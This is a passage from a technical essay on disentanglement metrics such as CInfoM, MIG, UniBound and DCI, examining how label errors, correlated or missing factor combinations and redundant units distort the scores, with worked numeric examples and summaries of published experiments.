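At 99% agreement, knowing $s_2$ leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about $s_1$. CInfoM divides by this small number, so it also magnifies any error in the estimates. Suppose the estimate for the wrong factor is too high by 0.02 bits and everything else is exact. The perfect code then gets these scores:

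| Agreement | Bits that remain | Normalized error | CInfoM of the perfect code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The problem gets worse with more factors because the ratio sums every entry in the column. With ten factors that each have 0.08 bits left and the same error in all nine wrong entries, the perfect code would score 0.23.

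An estimate can easily be off by 0.02 bits. With 20 bins for the unit and two binary factors, chance alone adds roughly 0.03 bits to the conditional information estimated from 1,000 pictures.

Each entry is the difference between two estimates, so it can also be negative. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding which behavioural variables a recorded neuron responds to, sets small negative values of conditional information to zero. This is sensible for a single neuron, but it would bias a score like CInfoM. It would remove errors below zero but keep those above, so pure units would look slightly mixed on average.

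### When the labels contain errors

More pictures reduce estimation errors, but they don't correct for wrong labels. Suppose a unit tracks the true value of factor 1 perfectly, factor 2 agrees with that value 90% of the time, and the label for factor 1 is wrong in 5% of the pictures, independently of factor 2.

Conditioning on the label no longer removes all the information that the two factors share. Where the label is wrong, factor 2 usually still matches the true value, and so does the unit. Factor 2 therefore helps predict the unit even when the label is known:

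- The label and factor 2 together carry 0.83 bits about the unit. Factor 2 alone carries 0.53 and the label alone 0.71.
- The unit's conditional information is therefore 0.30 bits about the label and 0.12 bits about factor 2.
- The uncertainty that remains is 0.58 bits for both, so the normalized entries are 0.51 and 0.20.
- The ratio is 0.72, which rescales to a CInfoM of 0.44.

This is better than InfoM's 0.15, but a unit that encodes exactly one factor should get 1. The score drops quickly as the labels get worse:

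| Wrong labels for factor 1 | Entry for factor 1 | Entry for factor 2 | CInfoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

At 10%, factor 2 predicts the true factor as well as the true factor's own label does, and the unit looks completely mixed. If factor 2 is the better predictor, the unit can get a misleadingly high score. With 99% agreement and 5% wrong labels, it scores a respectable 0.73, but its larger entry is for factor 2, which it doesn't encode.

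A missing label has the same effect. If a unit encodes an unlabelled factor, and two labelled factors each agree with it 90% of the time (independently of each other), the unit's entries are again 0.31 and 0.31, and its score is 0. Dorrell and colleagues warn neuroscientists about this. In a simulation, they trained a network to keep track of three objects whose positions were correlated. Each neuron encoded one object, but someone who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the neurons encoding the third were mixed.

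Computer-generated pictures have exact labels, so these errors don't appear on the standard test sets. They matter much more for properties that people have to judge, such as whether a text is sarcastic. A low CInfoM on such data may be due to inaccurate labels, and one can only rule this out by checking them.

### Discrete factors and the number of combinations

Both terms in the subtraction involve several factors at once. To estimate them, Dorrell and colleagues restrict the ordinary version to discrete factors and treat every combination of values as a separate class. The units can be continuous, because they use the same nearest-neighbour estimator as for InfoM. Someone with a continuous factor, such as an angle, has to divide it into intervals first. If the intervals are wide, the angle still varies within each one, and this variation acts like a label error.

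The number of classes also grows very fast with the number of factors. Ten binary factors have 1,024 combinations, and six factors with ten values each have a million. The nearest-neighbour estimator with *k* = 3 can use a combination only if it has at least four pictures. If every combination occurs only once, simple counting fails too, just as it does with very narrow bins.

For counts with $B$ bins, $V$ values of the factor and $M$ combinations of the other factors, the average error in the conditional information is roughly

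$$\frac{M(B-1)(V-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With 10,000 pictures, 20 bins and binary factors, this is 0.003 bits for two factors and 0.02 bits for five. For ten factors, the formula gives 0.7 bits, but it is no longer accurate because each combination of the other nine has only about 20 pictures. The plain table that InfoM uses needs no more data for ten factors than for two. CInfoM therefore suits a small set of carefully chosen factors. But leaving out a factor to reduce the data needed brings back the problem of missing labels if that factor is correlated with the others.

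Training methods can avoid estimating the dependence in bits. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) trains an encoder with one group of units for each attribute and penalizes any dependence between the groups that remains once the attribute is known. It uses a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish real codes from codes with shuffled parts. This provides a training signal, but not a score for comparing models.

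### Other scores for dependent factors

The simplest alternative is a correction to MIG. In *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*, Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021) keep the gap between the top two units but change the denominator. If the second unit is meant to encode another factor $s_j$, they divide by $H(s_i\mid s_j)$, the largest gap possible when both units are perfect. At 90% agreement, the perfect code's gap of 0.47 bits then gives a score of 1.

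Watcharasupat and Lerch tested this *dependency-aware MIG* on recordings of musical notes, with a variational autoencoder that they trained to encode brightness and depth, two closely related qualities of a sound. MIG stayed around 0.01 even when the two units clearly followed their factors. The corrected score reflected the improvement during training, but it went above 1, which they attribute to the behaviour of entropy for continuous variables.

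The score can also fall outside its normal range with discrete factors. In the rotated code at 90% agreement, with the sum assigned to $s_1$ and the difference to $s_2$, the gap for $s_1$ is 0.8 bits and the score is 0.8/0.47 = 1.71. The score for $s_2$ is −1.71. The correction assumes that the second unit is a perfect copy of its own factor, so it only works properly for codes that are already good. Like MIG, the score measures compactness, not modularity.

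Almudévar and Ortega avoid conditioning on the other factors altogether. They use two scores:

- **Minimality** is the largest share of a unit's total information that any single factor accounts for, $\max_i I(z_j;s_i)/I(z_j;X)$, where $X$ is the input. For a discretized unit, the denominator is simply the unit's entropy.
- **Sufficiency** is the largest share of a factor's information that any single unit holds, $\max_j I(s_i;z_j)/I(s_i;X)$.

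A perfect copy of $s_1$ gets a minimality of 1 however strongly $s_1$ is correlated with other factors, because $s_1$ explains everything in the unit. Since each estimate involves only one unit and one factor, the number of combinations doesn't matter. In an artificial test with four factors, which also included older scores such as MIG, the modularity score and DCI, only minimality and sufficiency reached 1 for a perfect code at every level of dependence.

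Minimality and CInfoM can give very different scores for the same unit. The table lists both scores, along with InfoM's, for single units with two binary factors. The factors take the same value 90% of the time, except in the exclusive-or example, where they are independent.

| Unit | InfoM | CInfoM | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of $s_1$ | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum $s_1+s_2$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
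| Exclusive-or of $s_1$ and $s_2$ | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $s_1$ and an unlabelled random bit | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| True $s_1$, with 5% wrong labels | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The sum gets a minimality of 0.66 because at 90% agreement either factor explains most of it. When the factors are independent, it gets 0.33. Almudévar and Ortega want the score to rise this way because they think that if a unit for a fruit's shape also encodes its colour, this matters less when the colour nearly always follows from the shape. For deletion, I think CInfoM's result is more useful, because the unit responds to both factors, and deleting it could damage the wrong ability on pictures where the factors differ.

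In the fourth row, minimality is the more useful score. The unit also encodes something unlabelled, perhaps part of another ability, which CInfoM does not measure. Minimality drops to 0.5, although it would drop just as far if the extra bit were harmless noise. Neither score can replace the other here, and a unit that scores high on both is a better candidate for deletion than one that scores high on only one.

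Almudévar and Ortega also compared their scores with the behaviour of 36 trained encoders on each of three image datasets. Minimality consistently tracked whether a unit changes only when someone changes its own factor, which is good evidence because that behaviour is measured separately. Sufficiency tracked how accurately a classifier could predict a factor from a single unit, which is less surprising because sufficiency itself measures how much the best single unit reveals about the factor.

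T-MEX asks the same conditional question as CInfoM and accepts continuous factors. Yao and colleagues tested it on three models that were supposed to encode one factor, $Z_1$, and neither of two correlated ones. They measured how much of each factor's variance they could predict from the model's output, and averaged T-MEX over 50 simulated datasets with 4,096 observations each:

| Model | T-MEX (0 is best) | $R^2$ for $Z_1$ | $R^2$ for $Z_2$ | $R^2$ for $Z_3$ |
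|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Insufficiently trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The deliberately mixed output predicts the two unwanted factors worse than the clean output does, so without conditioning, the mixed output would look purer. T-MEX identified both unwanted dependences in every dataset, but its result depends on the choice of statistical test.

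In stress tests by Joshi and colleagues, T-MEX was only partly robust to correlation, and none of the scores they examined met all four of their criteria. They did not include CInfoM, and their analysis doesn't cover discrete factors, so there is no comparable test of CInfoM.

*INTENSE* applies conditioning to real neurons. For two correlated behavioural variables, it calculates what fraction of a neuron's information about each one remains when the other is known. If only one fraction is below 0.1, the method drops that variable. If both are, it keeps the variable with more plain mutual information. At 90% agreement, the rule correctly assigns a copy of $s_1$ to $s_1$ alone and the sum to both factors. Above about 98.7% agreement, both fractions for the sum fall below 0.1, and the rule assigns a mixed neuron to a single variable. The method first tests for significant plain mutual information,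 so an exclusive-or neuron would never reach the conditional step.

*INTENSE* also classifies a pair of variables as synergistic or redundant by the sign of the difference between conditional and plain information, which equals $S-R$. This sign depends on the data as well as the neuron. For a neuron that always computes the sum of two binary factors, the difference is positive when the factors are independent and negative when they agree in more than about 77% of samples.

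Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, reverse the roles of factors and units to find copies that several units hold together. They ask how much information about one factor is unique to a single unit and how much the rest of the code also provides. These parts have no agreed definition, so Tokui and Sato calculate upper and lower bounds that hold for any definition with non-negative parts. Their score, UniBound, is based on the lower bound for unique information. In the code that hides a copy of the size behind a random bit, the size unit has no unique information about size, so the analysis detects the copy. But the analysis doesn't correct for correlation between factors. When the factors agree 90% of the time, only 0.47 bits about $s_1$ are unique to its unit in the perfect code, because the unit for $s_2$ provides the other 0.53.

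## When some combinations of factors never occur

CInfoM in effect compares pictures that differ in one factor and agree in all the others. If the data lack some of those pictures, some comparisons are impossible, but the score can still be a perfect 1.

### One missing combination

Take again the dataset in which small red, small blue and large red objects are equally common and large blue ones never occur. Let $s_1$ be 1 for large objects and $s_2$ be 1 for blue ones, and compare two possible units:

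| | Small red | Small blue | Large red | Large blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | one third | one third | one third | 0 |
| Unit for $s_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit for "$s_1$ and not $s_2$" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The units differ only on large blue objects, which the data lack.

Each factor has an entropy of 0.92 bits, and the two share 0.25 bits of mutual information. A code with one unit for $s_1$ and one for $s_2$ gets a MIG of 0.73, an InfoM of 0.57 and a CInfoM of 1. If "$s_1$ and not $s_2$" replaces the first unit, all three scores stay the same. If all four kinds of object were equally common, the replacement would have a CInfoM of 0.

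Conditioning doesn't help here because CInfoM tests whether a unit depends on colour by comparing objects of the same size, and only the small objects vary in colour. Both units are off for all of those. The units are on for the large objects, but these are all the same colour. The entry for colour is therefore 0, even though the data can't show whether colour matters while a unit is on.

No score in this field can distinguish two units that have the same activity for every combination of factors that occurs. Each score is a function of the joint distribution of factors and units in the data, and both units have the same joint distribution with the factors. This applies to DCI, whose probes train on the same pictures, and to T-MEX, whose tests use them too. Reweighting to decorrelate the factors can't help, since there are no large blue objects to give more weight to.

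With more factors, far more possible units fit the data. If 24 of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors never occur, about 17 million different on-off units match $s_1$ on the other 1,000, and only one of them also matches it on the missing 24.

If even a few large blue objects occur, the two units no longer have the same exact score. In the next table, the other three kinds of object make up equal shares of the remaining data.

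| Share of large blue objects | CInfoM of $s_1$ | CInfoM of "$s_1$ and not $s_2$" |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If large blue objects make up 0.1% of the pictures, a set of 10,000 contains about ten of them, and estimation error could easily hide a difference of 0.03 in the score. But the unit's activity on those ten pictures shows directly whether it is on or off. The score works poorly here because it weights each combination by how often it occurs.

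### Factors that determine one another

In the example above, knowing an object's colour still leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty about its size, so CInfoM has a nonzero denominator. If the other factors determine a factor completely, no uncertainty remains. The unit then can't carry any further information about that factor, and the entry is 0/0.

This happens in the circuit from Joshi and colleagues, where temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$ obey two laws:

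$$R=R_0\,(1+\alpha(T-T_0)) \qquad\qquad V=IR$$

Here $R_0$ is the resistance at a reference temperature $T_0$, and $\alpha$ depends on the material. Joshi and colleagues define the *effective dimensionality* of a set of factors as the number of factors minus the number of independent constraints. The circuit has an effective dimensionality of 2.

Temperature and resistance determine each other, and any two of resistance, current and voltage determine the third. All four denominators are therefore zero, and CInfoM is undefined for every unit, even in a code with exactly one unit per factor. Dividing the factors into intervals may still produce numbers, because the intervals for current and resistance don't fully determine the interval for voltage. But those numbers would depend on where the interval boundaries are, and we would learn little about the units from them.

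One solution is to drop the redundant factors, but the choice of which to keep affects which units look mixed. A unit that tracks voltage looks mixed when the only labels are temperature and current, but pure when they are resistance and voltage. The second set of labels makes a unit that tracks current look mixed instead. Joshi and colleagues point out that a network trained without labels has no access to Ohm's law, so they count a feature that tracks voltage as correct. In their view, the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation.

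Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, propose that such choices favour factors whose values can occur in every combination. Their example is the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by two coordinates along the sides or by a distance and an angle. On a rectangular field, any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the other, but the largest distances occur only in the direction of the corners. The rule therefore favours the coordinates. On a circular field it would favour distance and angle, so the choice depends partly on the range of the data.

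Joshi and colleagues tested how scores other than CInfoM behave when factors obey exact constraints. The DCI disentanglement of a perfect code fell in the test where the second factor was the cube of the first. The drop was largest with few factors, and more samples did not reduce it, whereas MCC and $R^2$ stayed near 1. DCI disentanglement fell because a decision tree uses only thresholds, and a threshold on a number is equivalent to a threshold on its cube, so the units that encode these two factors predict either one equally well. If the trees divide the importance evenly between the two units, a perfect code scores 0.83 with five factors and 0.98 with twenty.

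They add, correctly, that a linear probe can avoid this drop. Each factor's own unit already predicts that factor perfectly, so the other unit has nothing to add. Their explanation is that a normally distributed factor is linearly unrelated to its cube, but the correlation between the two is 0.77.

Another test removes units from a perfect code for ten factors. Removing a unit loses information if it encodes an independent factor, but not if it encodes a redundant one. A good score would distinguish the two cases.

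- When the redundant factor was a function of **one** other factor, as resistance is of temperature, $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 after its unit was gone. MIG and the InfoMEC scores fell anyway.
- When the redundant factor was a function of **two** others, as voltage is of current and resistance, no score recognized that the code was still complete. The results looked the same as for ten independent factors.
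- MCC stayed at 1 in every case, even when only one of the ten units was left, because it scores only the factors that it can match with a unit.

The second result depends partly on the range of the factors. If two independent factors vary around zero, their product has no linear correlation with either, so a linear probe can't predict it. Real currents and resistances are usually far from zero. If each varies independently by about 10% around its average, a linear probe explains 99.5% of the variance in their product, voltage. The probe might therefore easily detect that voltage is redundant in a real circuit, although it missed the corresponding relationship in the simulations.

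Joshi and colleagues conclude that detecting such constraints requires statistics involving more than two variables at once. CInfoM's denominator, $H(s_i\mid s_{-i})$, is one such statistic. Calculating it for every factor before scoring any unit would show which factors the others determine. But a factor can also appear to be determined by the others because the sample is too small. With ten yes-or-no factors and 200 pictures, for example, many combinations occur only once.

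Exact constraints between factors also limit what deleting a unit can remove. If an engineer removes the unit for resistance, the resistance can still be worked out from the unit for temperature, however pure both units are.

### Why networks mix factors when corners are missing

Missing combinations of factors also affect what a network learns. The main theorem of Dorrell and colleagues concerns networks that encode the factors in one linear layer and reconstruct them perfectly in another. The units' activity can't be negative, and training minimizes energy, the sum of squared activities and squared weights. For any dataset, the theorem gives the exact condition under which every unit in the lowest-energy network depends on at most one factor. The condition involves the extreme values that the factors reach together and the correlations between pairs of factors. It always holds if the data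 include, for every pair of factors, each combination of one factor's minimum or maximum with the other's, even if the factors are strongly correlated.

The corners matter because a unit needs a constant offset to keep its activity from going below zero. Suppose two uncorrelated factors each run from −1 to 1. Two separate units need an offset of 1 each, for a total energy of 1² + 1² = 2. A single unit for the sum needs an offset of 2 if both factors can be −1 at once, for an energy of 2² = 4. If that corner is missing and the sum never falls below −1.2, an offset of 1.2 is enough, and the energy is 1.2² = 1.44. The other energy terms cancel in this simple case, so mixing takes less energy than separating when the sum stays above about −1.41.

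The condition fails on the data without large blue objects. A network can save energy by partly replacing its separate units with one that is active only for small red objects. That unit is active in a third of the pictures, whereas units for "large" and "blue" are together active in two thirds. Missing combinations can therefore cause mixing in the network and also prevent a score from detecting it.

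To compare datasets with different kinds of dependence, Dorrell and colleagues use the *normalised multiinformation*:

$$\text{NI}=\frac{\sum_i H(s_i)-H(s)}{\sum_i H(s_i)-\max_i H(s_i)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, in bits. The denominator is the largest value this difference can have. NI is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if one factor determines all the others. The data without large blue objects have an NI of 0.27, and the earlier dataset in which size and colour match in 80% of the pictures has an NI of 0.28. The factors are almost equally dependent in the two datasets, but the theorem predicts separate units for the earlier dataset, where all four combinations occur, and some mixed units for the data without large blue objects.

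Dorrell and colleagues tested whether this pattern extends to nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. They changed the training data by cutting away one corner of the range, removing combinations from the middle, or adding correlations while keeping the full range. They compared CInfoM at equal values of NI.

**What–where regression.** The input is a 9 × 9 image with a single lit pixel. The image is divided into nine 3 × 3 regions, and the network has to report which region contains the pixel ("where") and which of the nine positions within that region it occupies ("what"). The network has one hidden layer of 25 units whose activities can't be negative, and its training penalizes large activities and weights. When all 81 combinations were equally common, making what and where independent, the hidden units separated the two. Without the constraints on activities and weights, the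 units mixed them even on this data.

Removing the combinations in one corner lowered CInfoM severely. At the same NI, two other changes lowered it less: repeating combinations along the diagonal, which correlates what with where but keeps the full range, and removing combinations along the diagonals from the centre outwards. Removing a single corner combination did not make the units mix the factors, but removing more of the corner did.

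An autoencoder with a nonlinear encoder and decoder received three factors, each with 21 possible values, and had to reconstruct them from six units. Removing a corner of the factor space again caused much more mixing than correlating the factors or leaving a gap in the middle.

Dorrell and colleagues applied the quantized-latent autoencoder of Hsu and colleagues to 12,288 realistic images from Isaac3D, with six varying factors. The model has 12 units and no explicit energy penalty on activities, but a strong weight penalty and the small number of values each unit can take restrict the code in a similar way. The three changes ranked in the same order as before, with cutting a corner doing the most damage.

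Mixing depends on how the inputs represent the factors, as well as on range. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) extend the theorem to networks whose inputs are linear mixtures of the factors. If the inputs represent two factors in overlapping directions, the penalty on weights favours overlapping directions in the code too. They give one dataset on which this overlap makes a network mix factors it would otherwise separate, and another on which it has the opposite effect. Knowing which combinations of factors occur in a dataset is therefore not enough to predict whether a network will mix them.

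A combination can also be too rare to have any effect. The original theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, so a corner counts however rarely it occurs. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on four points at the corners of a square, one of which made up 1% of the data. With a strong penalty on reconstruction errors, the network learned separate units for the factors. With a weaker penalty, it made errors on the rare point and mixed the factors. In a network trained on real data, a very rare combination may therefore have the same effect as a missing one.

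### Did the networks change, or only the score?

With exact estimates, a unit that copies one factor keeps a CInfoM of 1 on any data that leave some uncertainty about each factor, so cutting a corner from the data can't lower its score or make it look mixed. The cut can only hide mixing that would appear in the missing corner, so the true damage may be greater than the fall in CInfoM suggests.

Estimation errors can't easily explain the gap between the what–where datasets. CInfoM magnifies these errors when little uncertainty remains about one factor once the other is known. With two factors of equal entropy, the fraction that remains is exactly 1 − NI, so CInfoM magnifies errors by about the same amount in datasets with the same NI, whether they lack a corner or are merely correlated.

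Scores from the linear version of CInfoM, which suits the what–where task, are less certain. If its conditioning cancels out, as it does with separate regressions, correlation between the factors could lower the score by itself. Datasets with equal NI can differ in linear correlation, so this could affect one more than another.

Two other measurements don't depend on CInfoM. For the linear networks, Dorrell and colleagues generated many datasets, found the best network for each, and measured the largest angle between any unit's weight vector and the nearest factor axis. An angle of 0° means that every unit takes input from only one factor. The angle was zero on datasets that met the theorem's condition, and on the others it grew with the size of the violation. A measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not predict the angle. In one pair of datasets, removing a single critical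 data point changed the best network from one with pure units to one with mixed units.

The angle is strong evidence because a linear unit's weights determine its response to every input, including combinations that never occurred. If the weight on colour is zero, the unit ignores colour on large blue objects too. A score calculated from the data cannot guarantee that the unit ignores colour for combinations missing from the data.

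For the what–where networks, Dorrell and colleagues plotted *tuning curves*, which show a unit's activity for each pairing of what and where. Before the changes, each unit's activity varied along only one of the two axes. With more of the corner missing, some units' activity varied along both. This mixing is visible in the raw activities, so it is a real change in these networks. The plots show only example units, though, so they can't confirm the exact size of the fall.

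In another experiment, Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update their activity step by step, to produce two waves of different frequencies. They used a different measure, the share of each unit's activity at each frequency, which requires no conditioning on the other factor. When one frequency was twice the other, the units mixed them. The slower wave then completely determines the faster one, and large corners of their joint range are missing. When the ratio was irrational, the waves eventually came close to every combination of values, and the units kept them apart.

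The units also separated the two waves when their frequencies had a ratio such as 3 to 2. The waves then trace a single closed curve, so knowing the value of one leaves only a few possible values for the other, but the curve still reaches far enough into the corners for the units to separate them. CInfoM would be dividing by a small uncertainty here, even though the separation is clean.

Together, the weights, tuning curves and frequencies make it very likely that removing corners of the factor distribution changes the networks themselves. The evidence is weakest for the Isaac3D images, where it comes from CInfoM alone.

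### Building the missing combinations

If the data can't distinguish a unit for "large" from a unit for "large and not blue", an investigator can tell them apart by making one picture of a large blue object and looking at the unit's response.

This only makes sense if the missing combination could exist. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature. High places are usually cold, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. They consider altitude and temperature separate factors because such combinations are possible. An investigator who has no pictures of heated mountain rooms can take some, and a unit's response to them is informative.

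In experiments with 720 *normalizing flows*, a type of invertible network, Simon and colleagues found that full range can replace independence in training as well. They required each factor to change the observation in a direction at right angles to the directions for the other factors. With this constraint, the networks recovered dependent factors about as well as independent ones, provided all combinations were possible. They measured recovery with MCC, which correlation can inflate, and with a distance that is zero only if the network has recovered the factors. Networks without the constraint did poorly on both measures.

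No one can build a circuit in which the voltage differs from current times resistance. An investigator could edit the voltmeter's reading in the network's input image, but the edited image would show a faulty voltmeter. Testing a unit on such images would show whether it relies on the voltmeter, but not how it responds to voltage independently of current and resistance.

The link between temperature and resistance is easier to break because it depends on the material. A different resistor can have another resistance at the same temperature, so a dataset with a wider choice of circuits removes the constraint. But if the labels record the same position once on a linear scale and once on a logarithmic one, no experiment can separate the two labels, and the only remedy is to drop one.

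Some recent theory defines factors in a way that fits such tests better than the scores do. Matthes, Han and Shen (2026), in *Mechanistic Independence*, characterize factors by how they act on the observed variables, a definition that does not change when the distribution of the factors changes. Size and colour alter a picture in different ways regardless of how many large blue objects a dataset contains. A score calculated from recorded data can't use this definition unless someone can also change one factor and produce the resulting input.

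Even a possible combination can be hard to test fairly. The network has never encountered it, and editing an image to create it may leave traces, such as unnatural edges around a recoloured object. A unit that stays off might be reacting to those traces. An investigator can check this by using the same process to make familiar combinations. If the unit responds normally to recoloured objects in familiar combinations but not in the new one, the combination is a more likely cause than the editing.

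A unit for "large" may also fail on large blue objects because the network handles every unfamiliar picture badly, although the network that Träuble and colleagues tested did not. Whatever the cause, the failure matters to someone who wants to delete the unit. The unit was off for those pictures, so deleting it changes nothing there, and any ability to recognize large blue objects must depend on other units.

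With many factors, nobody can build every missing combination, but covering pairs is much easier. For twenty yes-or-no factors, eight well-chosen inputs can include all four combinations of every pair, although more are needed to identify which pair caused an unexpected response. Such a set would probably expose a unit that responds to large objects only when they are not blue, but it could easily miss one that responds to all large objects except those that are both blue and striped.

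## Networks with many more units than factors

Deleting a unit that encodes exactly one factor may have no effect, even if the data contain every combination of factors, because other units can encode the same factor. Modularity scores are computed for each unit separately, so they are the same whether one unit or fifty encode a factor. A network with many more units than labelled factors has more room for such copies, and it is also more likely to get a good score by chance.

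### Modular codes with fifty copies

Suppose a code has four independent factors and 200 units, with fifty exact copies of each factor. InfoM and the modularity score are both 1, but InfoC is 0.015, because the best unit for each factor accounts for a fiftieth of that factor's row. If one of the factors is size, any one of its fifty units still gives the size exactly after the other 49 are deleted.

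Hsu and colleagues and *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) both note that a code with more active units than factors can't be perfectly modular and perfectly compact at once, but it can come close. If four units copy the factors and each of the other 196 carries a thousandth of a bit about one factor, InfoM is still 1 and InfoC is 0.95. However, training may not push a network toward such a compact code. Carbonneau and colleagues cite an argument by Ridgeway and Mozer that redundancy makes training easier, because it gives the network more equivalent solutions to find.

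Compactness can also be low because a factor is split among units rather than copied. In the autoencoder that Hsu and colleagues built, each unit can take only ten values, while some factors in their datasets have up to 40. One unit can't hold such a factor, so the network divides it among several. InfoC gives the same score whether two units each hold a different half of a factor's information or each hold all of it, even though deleting one of the units loses information only in the first case.

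### Comparing a unit with all the others

UniBound, the score that Tokui and Sato base on partial information decomposition, takes a unit's information about a factor and subtracts the information that all the remaining units provide together. With $z_{-j}$ for all units except unit *j*, the score is

$$\text{UniBound}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{H(s_i)}\max_j\big[I(s_i;z_j)-I(s_i;z_{-j})\big]_+$$

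The plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

The difference is a lower bound on the information that only unit *j* provides. Subtracting cancels the redundant information, which the unit shares with the rest of the code, and leaves the unit's unique information minus that of the rest of the code. This can't be more than the unit's unique information.

MIG subtracts only the information in the second-best unit, so the earlier three-unit code with the hidden copy of the size scores a perfect 1 on MIG but 0 on UniBound.

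Tokui and Sato tested this difference with what they call *entanglement attacks*, which add units to a good code to spoil it. They began with five independent, normally distributed factors and five units. Each unit equals one factor plus noise (with a standard deviation of 0.1, against 1 for the factor) and carries 3.33 bits of information about that factor.

Their *redundancy attack* adds a rotated copy of the code. Each of the five new units is 0.6 times one original unit minus 0.4 times each of the other four. They multiply this mixture by a strength $\alpha$ and add noise with a variance of 1, so the copy is clearer when $\alpha$ is larger. Their formulas give the share of its original value that each score keeps:

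| Strength $\alpha$ | MIG | UniBound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 96% | 85% |
| 3 | 92% | 52% |
| 10 | 91% | 15% |
| No limit | 90% | 0% |

At the limit, the new units contain all the information in the five original ones, so the originals could be deleted without losing any. MIG hardly falls, because the best new unit for any factor carries only 0.32 bits about it on its own. MIG can be even less sensitive in a larger network. If a rotation spread each of 64 factors evenly over 64 new units, each new unit would carry about 0.01 bits about a given factor, and MIG would keep 99.7% of its value.

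Another attack, the *synergy attack*, hides information instead of copying it. It adds random noise to the original units and stores the noise in new ones, so subtracting the noise recovers the original code exactly. MIG and UniBound fall equally, to 15% at a strength of 1. The new units hold only noise and carry no information about any factor on their own, but deleting them loses 85% of the information about every factor because the noise can no longer be subtracted.

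Tokui and Sato also applied the redundancy attack to trained variational autoencoders. MIG fell slightly and UniBound fell sharply. Two older scores, which measure whether a unit's value stays constant while its factor is held fixed, did not change.

Copies also appeared in models that nobody had attacked. On dSprites, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than the β-VAE but a low UniBound, and further bounds showed that it held most factors redundantly. FactorVAE penalizes dependence between units, which it estimates with a second network. Tokui and Sato suspect that this network detected dependence between pairs of units but missed it among larger groups. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE, the β-TCVAE and FactorVAE all encoded the floor colour mainly in one unit but held the wall colour and object colour redundantly. These models had only six units for five or six factors, so copies don't require a large surplus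 of units.

### What UniBound leaves out

UniBound can also be low when a factor is split across units. Suppose a factor has 40 equally common values, numbered 0 to 39, and one unit encodes the tens digit and another the ones digit. The units carry 2 and 3.32 bits, so UniBound is (3.32 − 2)/5.32 = 0.25, although the two units share no information.

Tokui and Sato also derive an upper bound on a unit's unique information, which separates the two cases:

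$$\min\big\{I(s_i;z_j),\; I(s_i;z)-I(s_i;z_{-j})\big\}$$

The second term is the information about the factor that the whole code loses without unit *j*. Both terms are 3.32 bits for the unit with the second digit, but the second term is 0 for an exact copy. Anyone planning to delete a unit should therefore check this term as well as UniBound.

UniBound doesn't measure modularity either. Like MIG, it gives a perfect 1 to the packed code *s* + 2*c* with a constant unit beside it. Tokui and Sato leave packed units to future work. They saw few in their models, and those models scored poorly anyway. But before deleting a unit, one needs a separate score such as CInfoM to check that it doesn't also encode something else.

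### Codes that fool the standard scores

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, constructed codes for three factors with 11 values each. They divided the units into three groups and assigned one factor to each group in advance, so group $i$ should depend only on $s_i$. To compute their own modularity scores, they hold a group's factor constant, vary the other two, and measure how much the group's activity changes. A score of 1 means the activity doesn't change. The last column below uses variance as the measure of change.

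| Code | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | $s_1,s_2,s_3$ | $s_1,s_2,s_3$ | $s_3$ | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Complement | $s_2,s_3$ | $s_1,s_3$ | $s_1,s_2$ | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Misalignment | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Redundancy | $s_1,-s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

DCI disentanglement is 1 for all four codes, which is correct in the sense that every unit encodes one factor. But in the complement code, group 1 encodes every factor except $s_1$. Deleting group 1 to remove $s_1$ would leave both copies of $s_1$ in place, and it wouldn't remove $s_2$ or $s_3$ either, because each has another copy elsewhere.

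Completeness reflects the copies in the duplicate and complement codes, with scores close to the 0.57 and 0.61 expected if the probe divided importance evenly among all copies. In the redundancy code, an even division would give 0.83, so the reported 0.93 suggests that the probe favoured one of the two copies. Zhang and Sugiyama report a MIG of 1.00 for every code in the table, but the standard formula would give 0 for the duplicate and complement codes and 0.67 for the redundancy code, because exact copies leave no gap.

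The misalignment code is a much weaker counterexample because it only reorders the units. Computing DCI includes estimating which unit encodes which factor, so the order doesn't affect the score. The order matters only to someone who relies on labels assigned in advance.

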